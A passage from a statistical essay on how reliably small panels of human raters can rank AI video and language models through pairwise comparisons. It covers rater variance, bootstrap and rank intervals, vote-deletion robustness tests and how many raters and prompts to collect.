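A standard deviation of 0.18 between raters is enough to make Veo's lead over Kling no longer significant at the 5% level, since significance requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors. This is a small difference in taste. The average rater would choose Veo 56% of the time, compared with 52% for a rater one standard deviation below average and 60% for a rater one standard deviation above.

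More votes from the same people reduce only the first part of the variance. If τ is 0.5, ten times as many votes would lower the standard error from 0.26 to 0.25.

Veo's 1.49-logit lead over the weakest model is much safer, because it would exceed five standard errors even if τ for that pair were 0.5. A small panel can establish a large difference even when its members' tastes vary.

### Does low agreement harm the scores?

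*WorldJen* anticipates the objection that its raters often disagreed. Agreement was 66.9%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273. The paper argues that video preferences are subjective and that the narrow bootstrap intervals show the disagreement doesn't harm the scores. It adds that raters didn't know which model they were judging, that the three external raters cast 61% of the votes, and that the co-author's votes were highly consistent.

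The defence is right about random disagreement. If raters waver between two similar videos, their errors cancel out over thousands of votes, and the intervals correctly allow for the remaining error. Hiding the models' names also prevents raters from favouring a model on purpose.

However, the narrow intervals can't rule out differences in taste. If one person had cast all 2,696 votes with the same wins and losses, redrawing the votes would have produced the same intervals. The co-author's consistency, if anything, weakens the defence, because it is far higher than the agreement between raters, which suggests that the raters' tastes differ.

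Those differences may still matter little. Two raters can disagree about many individual videos and still prefer Veo to Kling equally often over 50 prompts, in which case τ is near zero. Checking this requires comparing how often each rater preferred Veo to Kling. The paper doesn't report that comparison, but readers could make it from the released votes.

### Redrawing raters or prompts

The simplest remedy is to resample votes in groups that share a source, such as all the votes from one rater. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk resample by rater. Each new sample repeats all the choices of some raters and leaves out others, and the program refits the scale to at least 500 such samples. If raters have different tastes, the scores will change from sample to sample and the intervals will widen.

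In simulated experiments with five items, the method's intervals had the right width on average, but with few observers an individual interval could easily be much too narrow or too wide. The paper advises "limited confidence even in the confidence intervals". The simulated observers all had the same view of the items and differed only by chance, so a panel with real differences of taste is a harder case.

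With five raters, the intervals are also too narrow on average if the error comes mainly from differences between people. Resampling five people understates the variance by a fifth, because a small sample tends to vary less than the population. The percentiles also ignore the uncertainty in estimating the population's spread from five people. If personal gaps follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval will contain the true average only about 85% of the time, or about 88% with seven equal raters.

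Error margins are also harder to estimate when some raters cast far more votes than others. If *WorldJen*'s seven raters were redrawn at random with replacement, about one sample in 50 would include none of the three people who cast most of the votes. Scores from that sample would rest on a few hundred votes, while scores from another might rest on several thousand.

Resampling prompts works better than resampling raters, because there are usually more prompts. The program keeps all the votes on a prompt together, and therefore all the votes on each video. Fifty prompts are enough for reasonable intervals if they resemble the requests people will give the models. The intervals still apply only to the same panel of raters.

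One can also redraw both raters and prompts in each round, weighting each vote by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. The resulting intervals account for clustering by rater and by prompt. They tend to be somewhat too wide because the method counts the randomness of single choices more than once, but they are still unreliable with only five raters.

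With one video per model and prompt, resampling can't show whether a model handled a prompt badly or had one unlucky attempt. *WorldJen* acknowledges this and proposes making three to five videos per prompt, with three expected to cut the variance to about a third and roughly halve the margins. Cutting the variance to a third would reduce the margins by 42% at most, and by less if part of the error comes from the choice of prompts or raters.

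### Fitting each rater separately

Another remedy is to fit a separate scale to each rater's votes and treat each rater's gap between the two models as a single data point. Five raters then give five data points, however many votes each person cast. Once the scales are fitted, the remaining arithmetic can be done on a pocket calculator.

Suppose that in the invented study the five raters' gaps between A and B are 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 logits. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the standard error of the mean is 0.34 / √5 = 0.15. With so few raters, the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. For five raters it is 2.78 instead of 1.96. This gives a margin of ±0.42, compared with ±0.25 from the independence formula for the same gap. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.82, which includes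 zero, so these five raters don't quite show that people in general prefer A.

| Equal raters | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.26 |
| 30 | 2.05 |

The t interval includes both the differences between raters and the random error in each rater's choices, since both make the five numbers vary. It doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts, because all five people judged the same ones. It also assumes that personal gaps roughly follow a bell curve and that the raters resemble a random sample of the people the claim is about, which colleagues of the researcher seldom do.

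Each rater must have judged enough pairs to support a separate scale. In *WorldJen*, the rater with 50 votes saw each pair of models only three or four times, and some of that person's scores could be infinite. Using only the three people who judged everything would avoid this problem, but the multiplier would be 4.30, which makes the interval very wide. Even if the three had identical tastes, their estimated gaps would typically vary by about 0.17 logits by chance, giving a margin of about ±0.43, much larger than Veo's lead of 0.24.

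The t interval is probably the best choice for a panel of about five to ten people who each judged every pair on many prompts. It is easy to explain, and readers can check it against a list of each rater's gaps.

### Giving each rater their own scores

If raters judged different numbers of pairs, a statistical model can estimate the shared scores and the differences between raters together. Mattos and Ramos's software does this by adding a *rater effect* to the Bradley–Terry model:

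score of item i for rater s = shared score of item i + rater s's deviation for item i

Raters' deviations from the shared scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the program estimates its standard deviation from the votes. A few votes give little information about a rater's taste, so the program keeps that rater's scores close to the shared ones. When a rater casts many votes, the program fits that rater's scores more closely to them, but the rater's influence on the shared scores grows less than in proportion to the number of votes. In *WorldJen*, someone who cast 750 votes would have less than 15 times the influence of someone who cast 50.

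Mattos and Ramos tried the model on panels about the same size as *WorldJen*'s. The raters were zoo animals: six gorillas, five chimpanzees and seven Japanese macaques, which chose between pictures of foods on a touchscreen. For all three species, a version with effects for individual animals did better than the ordinary model on a measure of how well a model should predict new choices.

The shared scores changed little, so the ordinary model had found roughly the right averages. But individual animals' scores for each food varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.58 to 0.78 logits, depending on the species. The gap between two foods combines the variation in both scores, so its standard deviation across animals would be 0.8 to 1.1 logits, at least four times the 0.18 that would undo Veo's lead. People judging how well a video follows a prompt may differ much less than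 gorillas choosing between foods. In another reanalysis, of how large a part 153 patients wanted in decisions about their treatment, the standard deviation was 3.6. The amount of variation evidently depends on the question, so each study has to measure it.

A panel of five can't precisely measure how much the gaps vary between raters. If five raters' gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The Bayesian model supplements the data with a prior on the standard deviation, so with very few raters the width of the intervals depends partly on the prior. It is sensible to fit the model with two or three different priors and report how much the intervals change.

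### Weighting raters by quality

Some models go further and give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* presents one called BBQ, which gives each rater a quality q between 0 and 1:

P(rater chooses i over j) = q × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − q) × ½

A rater of quality q follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks one of the two items at random. If an item has an 80% chance of winning under the model, a rater with a quality of 0.5 will choose it 65% of the time.

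The program has no advance information about who is reliable, so it starts with provisional scores and rater qualities. It then weights each vote by the probability that it was a real judgment and not a coin toss. Take a rater with a quality of 0.8 and a pair in which the better item should win 90% of the time. A vote for the better item gets a weight of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88, and a vote for the other item gets 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44. The program uses these weights to update the scores and qualities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Raters who often vote against the current scores get lower qualities, so their votes count for less in later rounds.

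This can help a great deal when some raters are careless. The paper tested BBQ on judgments of 28 image-compression models. It redrew the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the official winner of a compression contest first. Among raters who hadn't passed checks of their eyesight and screens, BBQ did so in 61% of samples, and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without rater quality in 24%. Among raters who had passed, both succeeded about 99% of the time or more. The order of the models as a whole hardly improved in either group. (Two of the three authors worked for a company that sells such rankings, and the company paid for this dataset, as the paper discloses.)

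Small expert panels benefit less from modeling rater quality, because BBQ needs several raters with many comparisons each before it can distinguish good raters from bad. On a set of image comparisons by only five raters, probably researchers themselves, BBQ's overall ranking matched the reference slightly less well than a ranking that ignored rater quality. This small difference is weak evidence, because the reference came from the full set of votes and the study had chosen its pairs adaptively.

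The greater danger is that the model treats every departure from the shared scores as noise. In the compression study, the model gave higher quality estimates to raters who agreed more with the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.55 in the screened group and 0.72 in the unscreened one. The paper presents this as evidence that the model identifies reliable raters, but a careful rater with unusual taste would also disagree with the ranking and receive less weight. Some unscreened raters agreed with the majority less than half the time, and a rate clearly below half suggests a different preference or a misunderstanding of the task rather than random answers.

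Weighting votes by confidence can also shift influence between raters. *WorldJen*'s raters recorded whether the better video was slightly, clearly or much better. The main scale ignores these labels, but a second score, which the authors tuned to match human preferences, weights these votes 1, 2 and 3. The co-author answered "much better" 56.5% of the time and the mathematician 5.2%, so their votes have average weights of 2.4 and 1.7. This gives the co-author about 40% more influence, though both judged the same 750 pairs and the authors say that the weighting affects individual comparisons and doesn't down-weight any rater as a whole.

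Suppose five raters each compare two models 100 times. Four of them choose model A 80 times, and the fifth, who is just as careful, chooses it 20 times. If all raters count equally, A wins 340 of 500 comparisons, or 68%. If a statistical model of rater quality classifies the fifth rater's choices as random and gives them no weight, A's win rate rises to 80%, and its lead grows from 0.75 to 1.39 logits. But if one user in five shares the fifth rater's taste, 68% is the right figure. The organiser should check the rater's consistency on repeated pairs before using such weights.

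## How firmly the data fix the rank order

Suppose that raters prefer one model to another 55% of the time in the long run. If votes are independent and a coin toss breaks tied totals, a study will rank the two models correctly about 76% of the time with 50 votes, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400.

Ranks can be uncertain even when scores are precise. Ten thousand votes on a pair give the share of wins to within about one percentage point, or 7 rating points. But if the true split is 50.5 to 49.5, the weaker model finishes ahead in about one study in six. When the gap is large, a few votes can establish the order even though they measure the size of the gap poorly. If one model's true win rate is 90%, 20 votes leave the gap uncertain by about 1.5 logits either way, but the weaker model finishes ahead in fewer than one study in 100,000.

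Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, note that a small error in a score may change no ranks or may move a model by a whole place. The sign of the gap between two scores alone determines which model ranks higher, so statements about ranks should rest on error margins for gaps, not for single scores.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

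Two models' scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, though readers of a leaderboard often treat such models as tied. Requiring separate intervals is too strict because the errors in two scores seldom both reach their limits in opposite directions. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors of a single score, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level.

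In *WorldJen*, the intervals for Wan v2.2 (1500 to 1538) and LTX-2 (1460 to 1500) touch. The gap between the two models is 39 points, with a standard error of about 16 if the votes are independent. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time.

If two models' intervals don't overlap, the gap between the models is significant, provided the intervals are wide enough. *WorldJen*'s intervals are too narrow for claims about a new panel of raters.

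### Rank ranges from resampling

A bootstrap produces a new order each time it refits the scale. The organiser can report each model's range of ranks in the middle 95% of refits and the share of refits in which the leader finishes first. For Veo, the leader in *WorldJen*, that share would be above 99% if the votes were independent. If the gap between Veo and Kling varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the chance that Veo would lead falls to about 92%, or to about 83% at 0.5 logits.

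The share of refits in which a model leads is not quite the probability that it is truly best, because resampling starts from the observed data and treats an accidental lead as real. Even if two models are exactly equal, in about one study out of ten one of them will lead in more than 95% of refits.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested bootstrap rank ranges on simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models. The ranges contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but 66% of the time when some were. A model in a three-way tie for second place has the true ranks 2, 3 and 4, and its range must include all three to count as correct. The simulations used test scores instead of votes, but the bootstrap would mistake chance gaps between tied models for real ones with either kind of data.

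### Rank ranges from tests of the gaps

A safer method starts by testing the score gap between every pair of items. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a free program that does this. For each item, the program counts how many others score significantly higher and how many significantly lower. If two of six models are significantly better than model C and one is significantly worse, C's rank lies between 3 and 5.

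The tests must allow for the number of gaps. Six models have 15, and if all six were equal, testing each gap separately at the 5% level would find at least one false difference more than a third of the time. *Csranks* therefore simulates how large the biggest error among the gaps is likely to be. If the scores are equally precise, the multiplier for the standard error rises from 1.96 to about 2.5 for one model chosen in advance, because only its five gaps matter. For ranges that hold for all six models at once, it rises to about 2.85.

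The larger figure also appears in Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing several averages. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses that test to derive rank ranges for hospitals and similar institutions. Neuhof and Benjamini instead use Holm's correction, which starts with the smallest p-value and the strictest threshold, then relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value until one misses its threshold. Their ranges contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time, with or without ties.

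In the invented study of six models, the standard error of the gap between two models is 0.13 logits if the votes are independent, so two models must differ by about 0.36 logits to count as separate. In the earlier example, where five raters disagreed about A and B, the standard error was 0.15 logits. If raters disagree about equally on every pair, two models must differ by about 3.1 standard errors, or 0.48 logits.

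| Model | Score | Rank range if votes are independent | Rank range allowing for five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | −0.1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| E | −0.4 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| F | −1.0 | 6 | 6 |

Any model whose range includes 1 might be the best. Only A's does if the analysis treats the votes as independent, but B's does too if it accounts for differences between raters.

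Rank ranges are often wide even in large studies. In Chetverikov and colleagues' example from PISA, an international comparison of students' test results, the United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a range of 7th to 23rd.

The guarantee behind *csranks* holds only for large samples, and five raters are a small sample for a claim about people in general, however many votes they cast. Exact methods exist for some kinds of data, such as opinion polls in which each respondent picks one party. Fang and colleagues point to a recent method for ranks that avoids the large-sample approximation, but neither this method nor the exact ones can make votes by the same person independent.

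The width of a range depends on what the analyst treats as the unit of data. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compares ranges based on single observations, on subjects and on variations of the prompt. It also treats models as equal unless their accuracy differs by more than 2%. That margin made clearly separate ranges overlap, whichever unit the analysis used. A large study can detect differences too small to matter, so an organiser could likewise decide in advance to count a split closer than, say, 52 to 48 as a tie.

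### Tiers

Models that can't be separated seldom form tiers with clear boundaries. In the invented study, if the votes are treated as independent, C is significantly better than E, but D can't be separated from either and so belongs with both. If the analysis allows for there being only five raters, no model from A to E can be separated from its neighbours, although A is clearly better than C.

A ranking can show this with a bar beside each set of models that the data cannot separate. The bars can overlap, with one beside C and D and another beside D and E. Avelar Menendez and colleagues similarly recommend a partial order, which ranks one model above another only where the data support it.

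*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule behind the tiers of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The rule gives ranks of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 in the invented study with independent votes. E ranks fourth, although four models have higher scores, because its interval overlaps D's. The rule gives the best rank each model could plausibly have, but not the worst.

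### Deleting the votes that matter most

Huang and colleagues' main question is whether removing a tiny fraction of the votes could change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so their program takes a shortcut:

1. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. It lists every pair with one model inside the top group (the top one, three or five, for example) and one outside, and starts with the closest pair.
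3. It estimates how much the gap between those two models would change if each vote were missing. Surprising results, such as a strong model's loss to a weak one, have the most influence.
4. It removes the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a set limit, and refits the model to see whether the order really changes.
5. If the order holds, it moves on to the next pair.

Because of the refit, every reversal the program reports is real. But it can miss some, so finding none doesn't prove that a ranking is safe from reversal. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

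| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by an AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
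| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, one of them lost to a much weaker model, once on a request for help with a Python package and once on a request for programming project ideas. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it favoured the GPT-4 version both times. They suggest that the two voters had unusual preferences, which may be true. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts some upsets, and removing only those that hurt one language model would bias the scale.

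Grouping models into tiers based on intervals made the ranking only somewhat more robust. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. A model may lie so close to a tier's boundary that a few votes can move it across.

MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the judges' expertise probably explain why its ranking is harder to overturn. But MT-bench also has only six models, while Chatbot Arena's data covered dozens. With more models, each pair accounts for a smaller share of the votes. If the gaps between models and the votes per pair stayed the same, going from 6 models to 60 would cut the share of votes needed for a reversal to about a twelfth.

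The top rank is also harder to overturn when the leader is further ahead. When Huang and colleagues removed all of the second-placed model's votes from the Chatbot Arena data, overturning the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. When the votes of the second- to fifth-placed models were all removed, it took 63.

In a small study where every pair has the same number of comparisons, finding the fewest deletions that reverse two models' ranks needs no special program. The number is the difference between their win totals plus one, and the deleted votes are all wins of the higher model over the lower. In the invented study, C has 263 wins and D has 236, so removing 28 of the 1,500 votes (1.9%) puts D ahead. Reversing A and B takes 52 deletions (3.5%).

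### Worst-case deletion and sampling error

The deletion test selects the most damaging votes, whereas sampling error is random and as likely to help a model as to hurt it. To show the difference, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times for each dataset. Chatbot Arena's top model stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, each of which removed about 575 votes, although removing two well-chosen votes was enough to displace it. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

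A lead can be statistically secure even if deleting a small share of the votes would reverse it. Suppose one model beats another by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The lead of 10,000 is ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation if the votes are independent. Yet deleting about 1% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, would reverse the order. A lead of 55 to 45 is only as large as its standard error, but it would survive the deletion of any nine of the 100 votes.

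The standard error of the gap is the right guide to random variation. The deletion test is relevant when a small group of votes could share a fault, for example because they come from one company's employees or from an automated script. It also doesn't assume that the votes are independent. A failed test is a reason to find out where the decisive votes came from, but only a fault in those votes would justify discarding them.

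### Leaving out one rater at a time

For a small panel, the organiser can adapt the deletion test by removing each rater's votes in turn and refitting the scale, which takes five fits for a panel of five. These refits, described earlier as a way to examine a suspicious rater, also show whether the order depends on any one person, including raters who did nothing wrong.

Suppose the five raters' personal gaps between C and D in the invented study are −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 logits. The average is 0.2, as in the table of scores. Without the last rater, it is about −0.03, and D moves ahead. C's lead comes entirely from one rater, but readers could not tell this from the scores or the 28-vote deletion count. Publishing each model's rank in the full panel and in all five refits would reveal it.

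Passing this test is weak evidence for the published order. If two models are equally popular among people in general, and the gaps that individual raters see between them follow a bell curve, the leader in a panel of five will stay ahead whichever rater is left out slightly more than half the time. Failing is more informative, because it means that one more or one fewer rater could have changed the order.

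When raters cast very different numbers of votes, the ranking depends most on those who cast the most. In *WorldJen*, three people supplied 83% of the votes, so Veo's lead over Kling would be more convincing if it held with any one of them removed. The same check works for prompts, though removing one of 50 should rarely change the order.

### When the order depends on the opponents

A panel's majority preferences can be circular even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

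When three items beat one another in a cycle at the same win rate, their Bradley–Terry scores are equal if every pair is compared equally often. Otherwise, the number of comparisons per pair determines the order. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 90 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 90, and C beats A in 6 of 9. All three win rates are 67%, but the fitted scores put A about 1.03 logits above C, which implies that A should beat C 74% of the time, although it won only a third of their comparisons. The estimated gap between A and C comes mostly from their results against B. If A and B had been the pair compared only nine times, the same win rates would have put B first and A last.

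The model can also fit badly when the preferences contain no cycle. Fang and colleagues note that it requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Real preferences can break this rule, for example when A and C have similar qualities and B has quite different ones.

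When the rule fails, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included, even in a balanced study. Suppose model A beats model B by 55 votes to 45. A new model then draws with A, 50 to 50, but loses to B by 65 to 35. B now has 110 wins and A has 105, so B ranks first even though the votes between A and B have not changed.

To check for this, the organiser can compare each pair's actual wins with the number that the fitted scores predict:

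standardised difference = (actual wins − predicted wins) / √( n × p(1 − p) )

where n is the number of comparisons of that pair and p is the predicted win rate. In the circular example, A has 3 wins over C where the model predicts 6.6, a standardised difference of −2.8. The squares of these differences, added over all pairs, give an overall test. For six models, the sum should average 10 if the model is right and the votes are independent, and it should exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. Votes that share prompts and outputs raise the sum even when the model fits. With the clustering by video pair estimated for *WorldJen*, the average would be about 16.5, so a sum of 20 would be unremarkable.

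With very few raters, cycles often arise by chance. If five raters vote independently on each pair of three equally good essays, the majority votes form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) a quarter of the time. A cycle deserves attention when each of its majorities is large or when it recurs on new prompts.

If the misfit is real, the simplest remedy is to publish the win rate for every pair. The organiser can also rank models by their average win rate against all the others, counting each opponent equally. This is a version of the Borda count, which Fang and colleagues mention as an alternative that needs no underlying scores. It removes the influence of unequal schedules, but the ranking still depends on which models are in the study.

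The mix of prompts can also change the order. Avelar Menendez and colleagues analyzed about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, letting each model's score vary with prompt length. As prompts grew longer, the estimated order of five older models changed, and the rank ranges widened until several models could no longer be separated. A single overall order averages over such differences, so a site whose users write longer prompts may get a different order even if its raters are equally careful.

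### Ties and the number of comparisons

Ties leave fewer votes to decide the order. If the two models have a true split of 55 to 45 and half of 100 votes are random ties, the remaining 50 votes put the better model ahead 76% of the time, compared with 84% without ties. With 88 ties, the figure is about 63%.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, studied both ties and the number of comparisons. They compared Bradley–Terry rankings with rankings from ordinary measures such as accuracy. A program, rather than human raters, picked the output closer to the correct answer as the winner, so the results include none of the differences between raters that are a problem for a small panel.

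One experiment replaced randomly chosen outcomes with ties in comparisons of text generators. When half of the outcomes were ties, the pairwise ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by average score. The paper calls this strong, but the test had only five models. If 0.8 is a rank correlation, like the others in the paper, it corresponds to two separate pairs of neighbouring models swapping places.

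Another experiment used nine programs that detect abusive comments. Rounding their outputs to yes or no made 88% of comparisons ties. The Bradley–Terry strengths then all fell between 0.089 and 0.122, a range of only about 0.3 logits. The order still resembled the order by accuracy; the main exception was a program that dropped from third to fifth. Counting ties as half-wins had squeezed the scores together, so small errors could move a program by a place or two.

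To see how many comparisons a stable order requires, Levtsov and Ustalov drew between 10 and 1,000 comparisons per pair and counted how far the ranking differed from one based on 100,000 per pair. They settled on

comparisons per pair = 12 × m × log(m)

where m is the number of models. With natural logarithms, this gives about 129 for six models, slightly more than the 100 in the invented study. They chose the multiplier of 12 by trial and error on their own data, and the formula ignores how close the models are. For two models considered alone, 129 independent votes give the right order about 87% of the time when the true split is 55 to 45, but only about 59% of the time when it is 51 to 49.

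## How many raters, prompts and comparisons to collect

An organiser who can afford 1,000 votes on a pair of models has to decide how many people will cast them and on how many prompts. This matters because votes that share a rater or a prompt also share errors. An approximate planning formula for the gap between the two models' scores is

variance of the gap = (SD between raters)² / raters + (SD between prompts)² / prompts + 4 / votes

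The standard deviation (SD) between raters measures how much the gap between two models varies from rater to rater. The SD between prompts measures how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt, including the effect of lucky and unlucky answers. The last part, the random error in single choices, is 4 / votes for evenly matched models and 6.25 / votes if one model wins 80% of the time. In a study of six models, results against the other four reduce this part to about a third of its size, provided every pair gets the same number of votes.

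Suppose the SD is 0.3 logits between raters and 0.8 between prompts, and every rater judges every prompt once. The table shows three ways to collect 1,000 votes.

| Raters | Prompts | Rater part | Prompt part | Vote part | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.19 |

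Fifty raters give a larger standard error than five here because they judge only 20 prompts. The best split is about 12 raters and 83 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.14. With five raters, differences between raters alone add 0.3² / 5 = 0.018 to the variance, so no number of prompts or votes can bring the standard error below 0.13.

Raters don't all have to judge the same prompts. If 20 raters each judge 50 prompts of their own, the study covers 1,000 prompts and the standard error falls to 0.10. But then nobody can measure agreement, because no two raters have judged the same answers. Giving each prompt to two raters solves this, and the standard error is still 0.10, though the study covers only 500 prompts. Using more prompts also means generating more outputs, which costs little for text but may cost more than the raters for video.

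### How many raters a given gap requires

Suppose the organiser wants to detect a gap of 0.4 logits, which means that people prefer one model about 60% of the time. The gap counts as detected if the 95% t interval described earlier, which is wider for small panels, excludes zero. The table gives the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the SDs are as before and each vote is on a new prompt.

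| Raters | Votes needed on the pair |
|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough (the chance never exceeds about 60%) |
| 10 | About 650 |
| 20 | About 335 |
| 50 | About 260 |

Increasing the number of raters from five to ten makes the study possible, but increasing it from 20 to 50 saves only about 75 votes. These figures depend heavily on the SD between raters. If it were 0.15 instead of 0.3, five raters and about 700 votes would be enough.

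The organiser has to estimate both SDs from a pilot study or similar work. Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of the SD between prompts. If two models are about equal overall, two people who judge the same answers agree about 56% of the time when this SD is 0.8 logits, 63% when it is 1.3 and 70% when it is 2. The correlation of about 0.25 estimated earlier for *WorldJen* corresponds to an SD of about 1.3 logits.

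A small pilot provides much less information about the SD between raters, so planning with a value near the high end of the plausible range is safer. If raters differ less than that, the only downside is having recruited a few more than necessary.

### What happened when researchers cut panels down

Another approach is to discard some raters from a large study and check whether its results hold. Four recent studies did this and reached very different conclusions.

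Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, compared seven programs that read text aloud in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons. The researchers ranked the programs using random subsets of the raters and calculated the rank correlation with the full leaderboard. Reaching their target correlation of 0.95 took about 100 raters for seven programs and about 200 for five.

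Fewer programs needed more raters because an average rank correlation of 0.95 is a stricter target for a short list. If two neighbours among seven programs swap places, the correlation is still 0.96. Among five, the same swap lowers it to 0.90, so the target allows a swap in only half of the subsets.

A hundred raters spread evenly over ten languages is only about ten native speakers per language. Each rater made about 63 comparisons on average, so 100 raters supplied roughly 6,000. With 200 raters, about 1,000 different sentences were enough for five or seven programs. At these sizes, the intervals around the scores were still 17 to 21 rating points wide on average, while the programs in second and third place were only about 5 points apart.

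Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, reached a high correlation with far fewer people. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting. Each panel of five compared 50 paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. On average, one expert's ranking correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's ranking, and a ranking from three experts correlated at 0.95.

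Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had six professional annotators assess images from four models, skill by skill. For every skill, the ranking from four annotators had a correlation above 0.8 with the full panel's ranking. They took this as evidence that a modest panel gives stable rankings, but with only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking still leaves a correlation of 0.8. The annotators also rated images and answered questions about them instead of choosing between pairs, so the result applies only indirectly to paired comparisons.

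Small panels did worst with food. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from untrained consumers, at least 100 per product, of how closely plant-based foods resembled the meat or dairy foods they imitate. For pairs of similar products, it measured how often one person's ratings gave the same order as the rest of the panel's. The median was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Panels of three reached 68.5% and panels of five 72.5%.

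Much of the contrast between the paintings and the food arises because the experts agreed with each other more than the tasters did. Two experts' rankings of the paintings correlated at 0.74 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for split halves, gives a reliability of about 0.93 for the average of five such rankings. Krippendorff's alpha for the tasters was only 0.077, which gives a reliability of about 0.29 for five people and 0.89 for a hundred.

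The experts had several advantages. They were specialists from fine-arts academies and worked from a written rubric. The paintings differed widely in quality, because the researchers had chosen good, medium and poor ones. Each expert also saw every painting in about 24 comparisons, so occasional mistakes averaged out. A consumer rating similar brands of plant-based burger has none of these advantages. Raters comparing leading AI models are probably somewhere in between, since they may be experts, but the models are often close in quality.

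### Why a subset agrees with its own panel

Comparing a few raters with a full panel that includes them makes the few look more reliable than they are, because their own votes count toward the panel's result. If five raters with unrelated opinions ranked many items, each rater's scores would still correlate with the panel's average at √(1/5), or about 0.45, because that rater supplies a fifth of the average. In general, the average of k such raters would correlate with the average of all n at √(k/n).

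| Raters taken from a panel of five | Correlation with the full panel, painting experts | Correlation if raters had nothing in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The experts clearly shared opinions, but the last row shows that a high correlation can mean little. Zhao and colleagues got 0.98 by leaving out one expert at a time, and five people with no opinions in common would have reached 0.89. With four of six raters, as in Eldesokey and colleagues' study, people with no opinions in common would reach 0.82 (a little lower for ranks than for scores), so a correlation just above 0.8 is almost no evidence of stability.

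Comparing separate groups avoids the problem. The split-half correlation in Zhao and colleagues' panels averaged 0.84. If any two experts correlate at 0.74, the correlation with a new panel of five should be about 0.83 for one expert, 0.91 for three and 0.93 for five. These are still good results, but a second panel of five would not reproduce the first one's ranking exactly.

Overlap between the subset and the full panel hardly matters in the speech study, because the 100 raters were about 5% of the panel. In the food study, Thomas and colleagues removed each person's own ratings from the average before scoring that person. An organiser cutting down a panel of five or ten should do the same, or compare subsets with no raters in common.

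### Choosing the pairs

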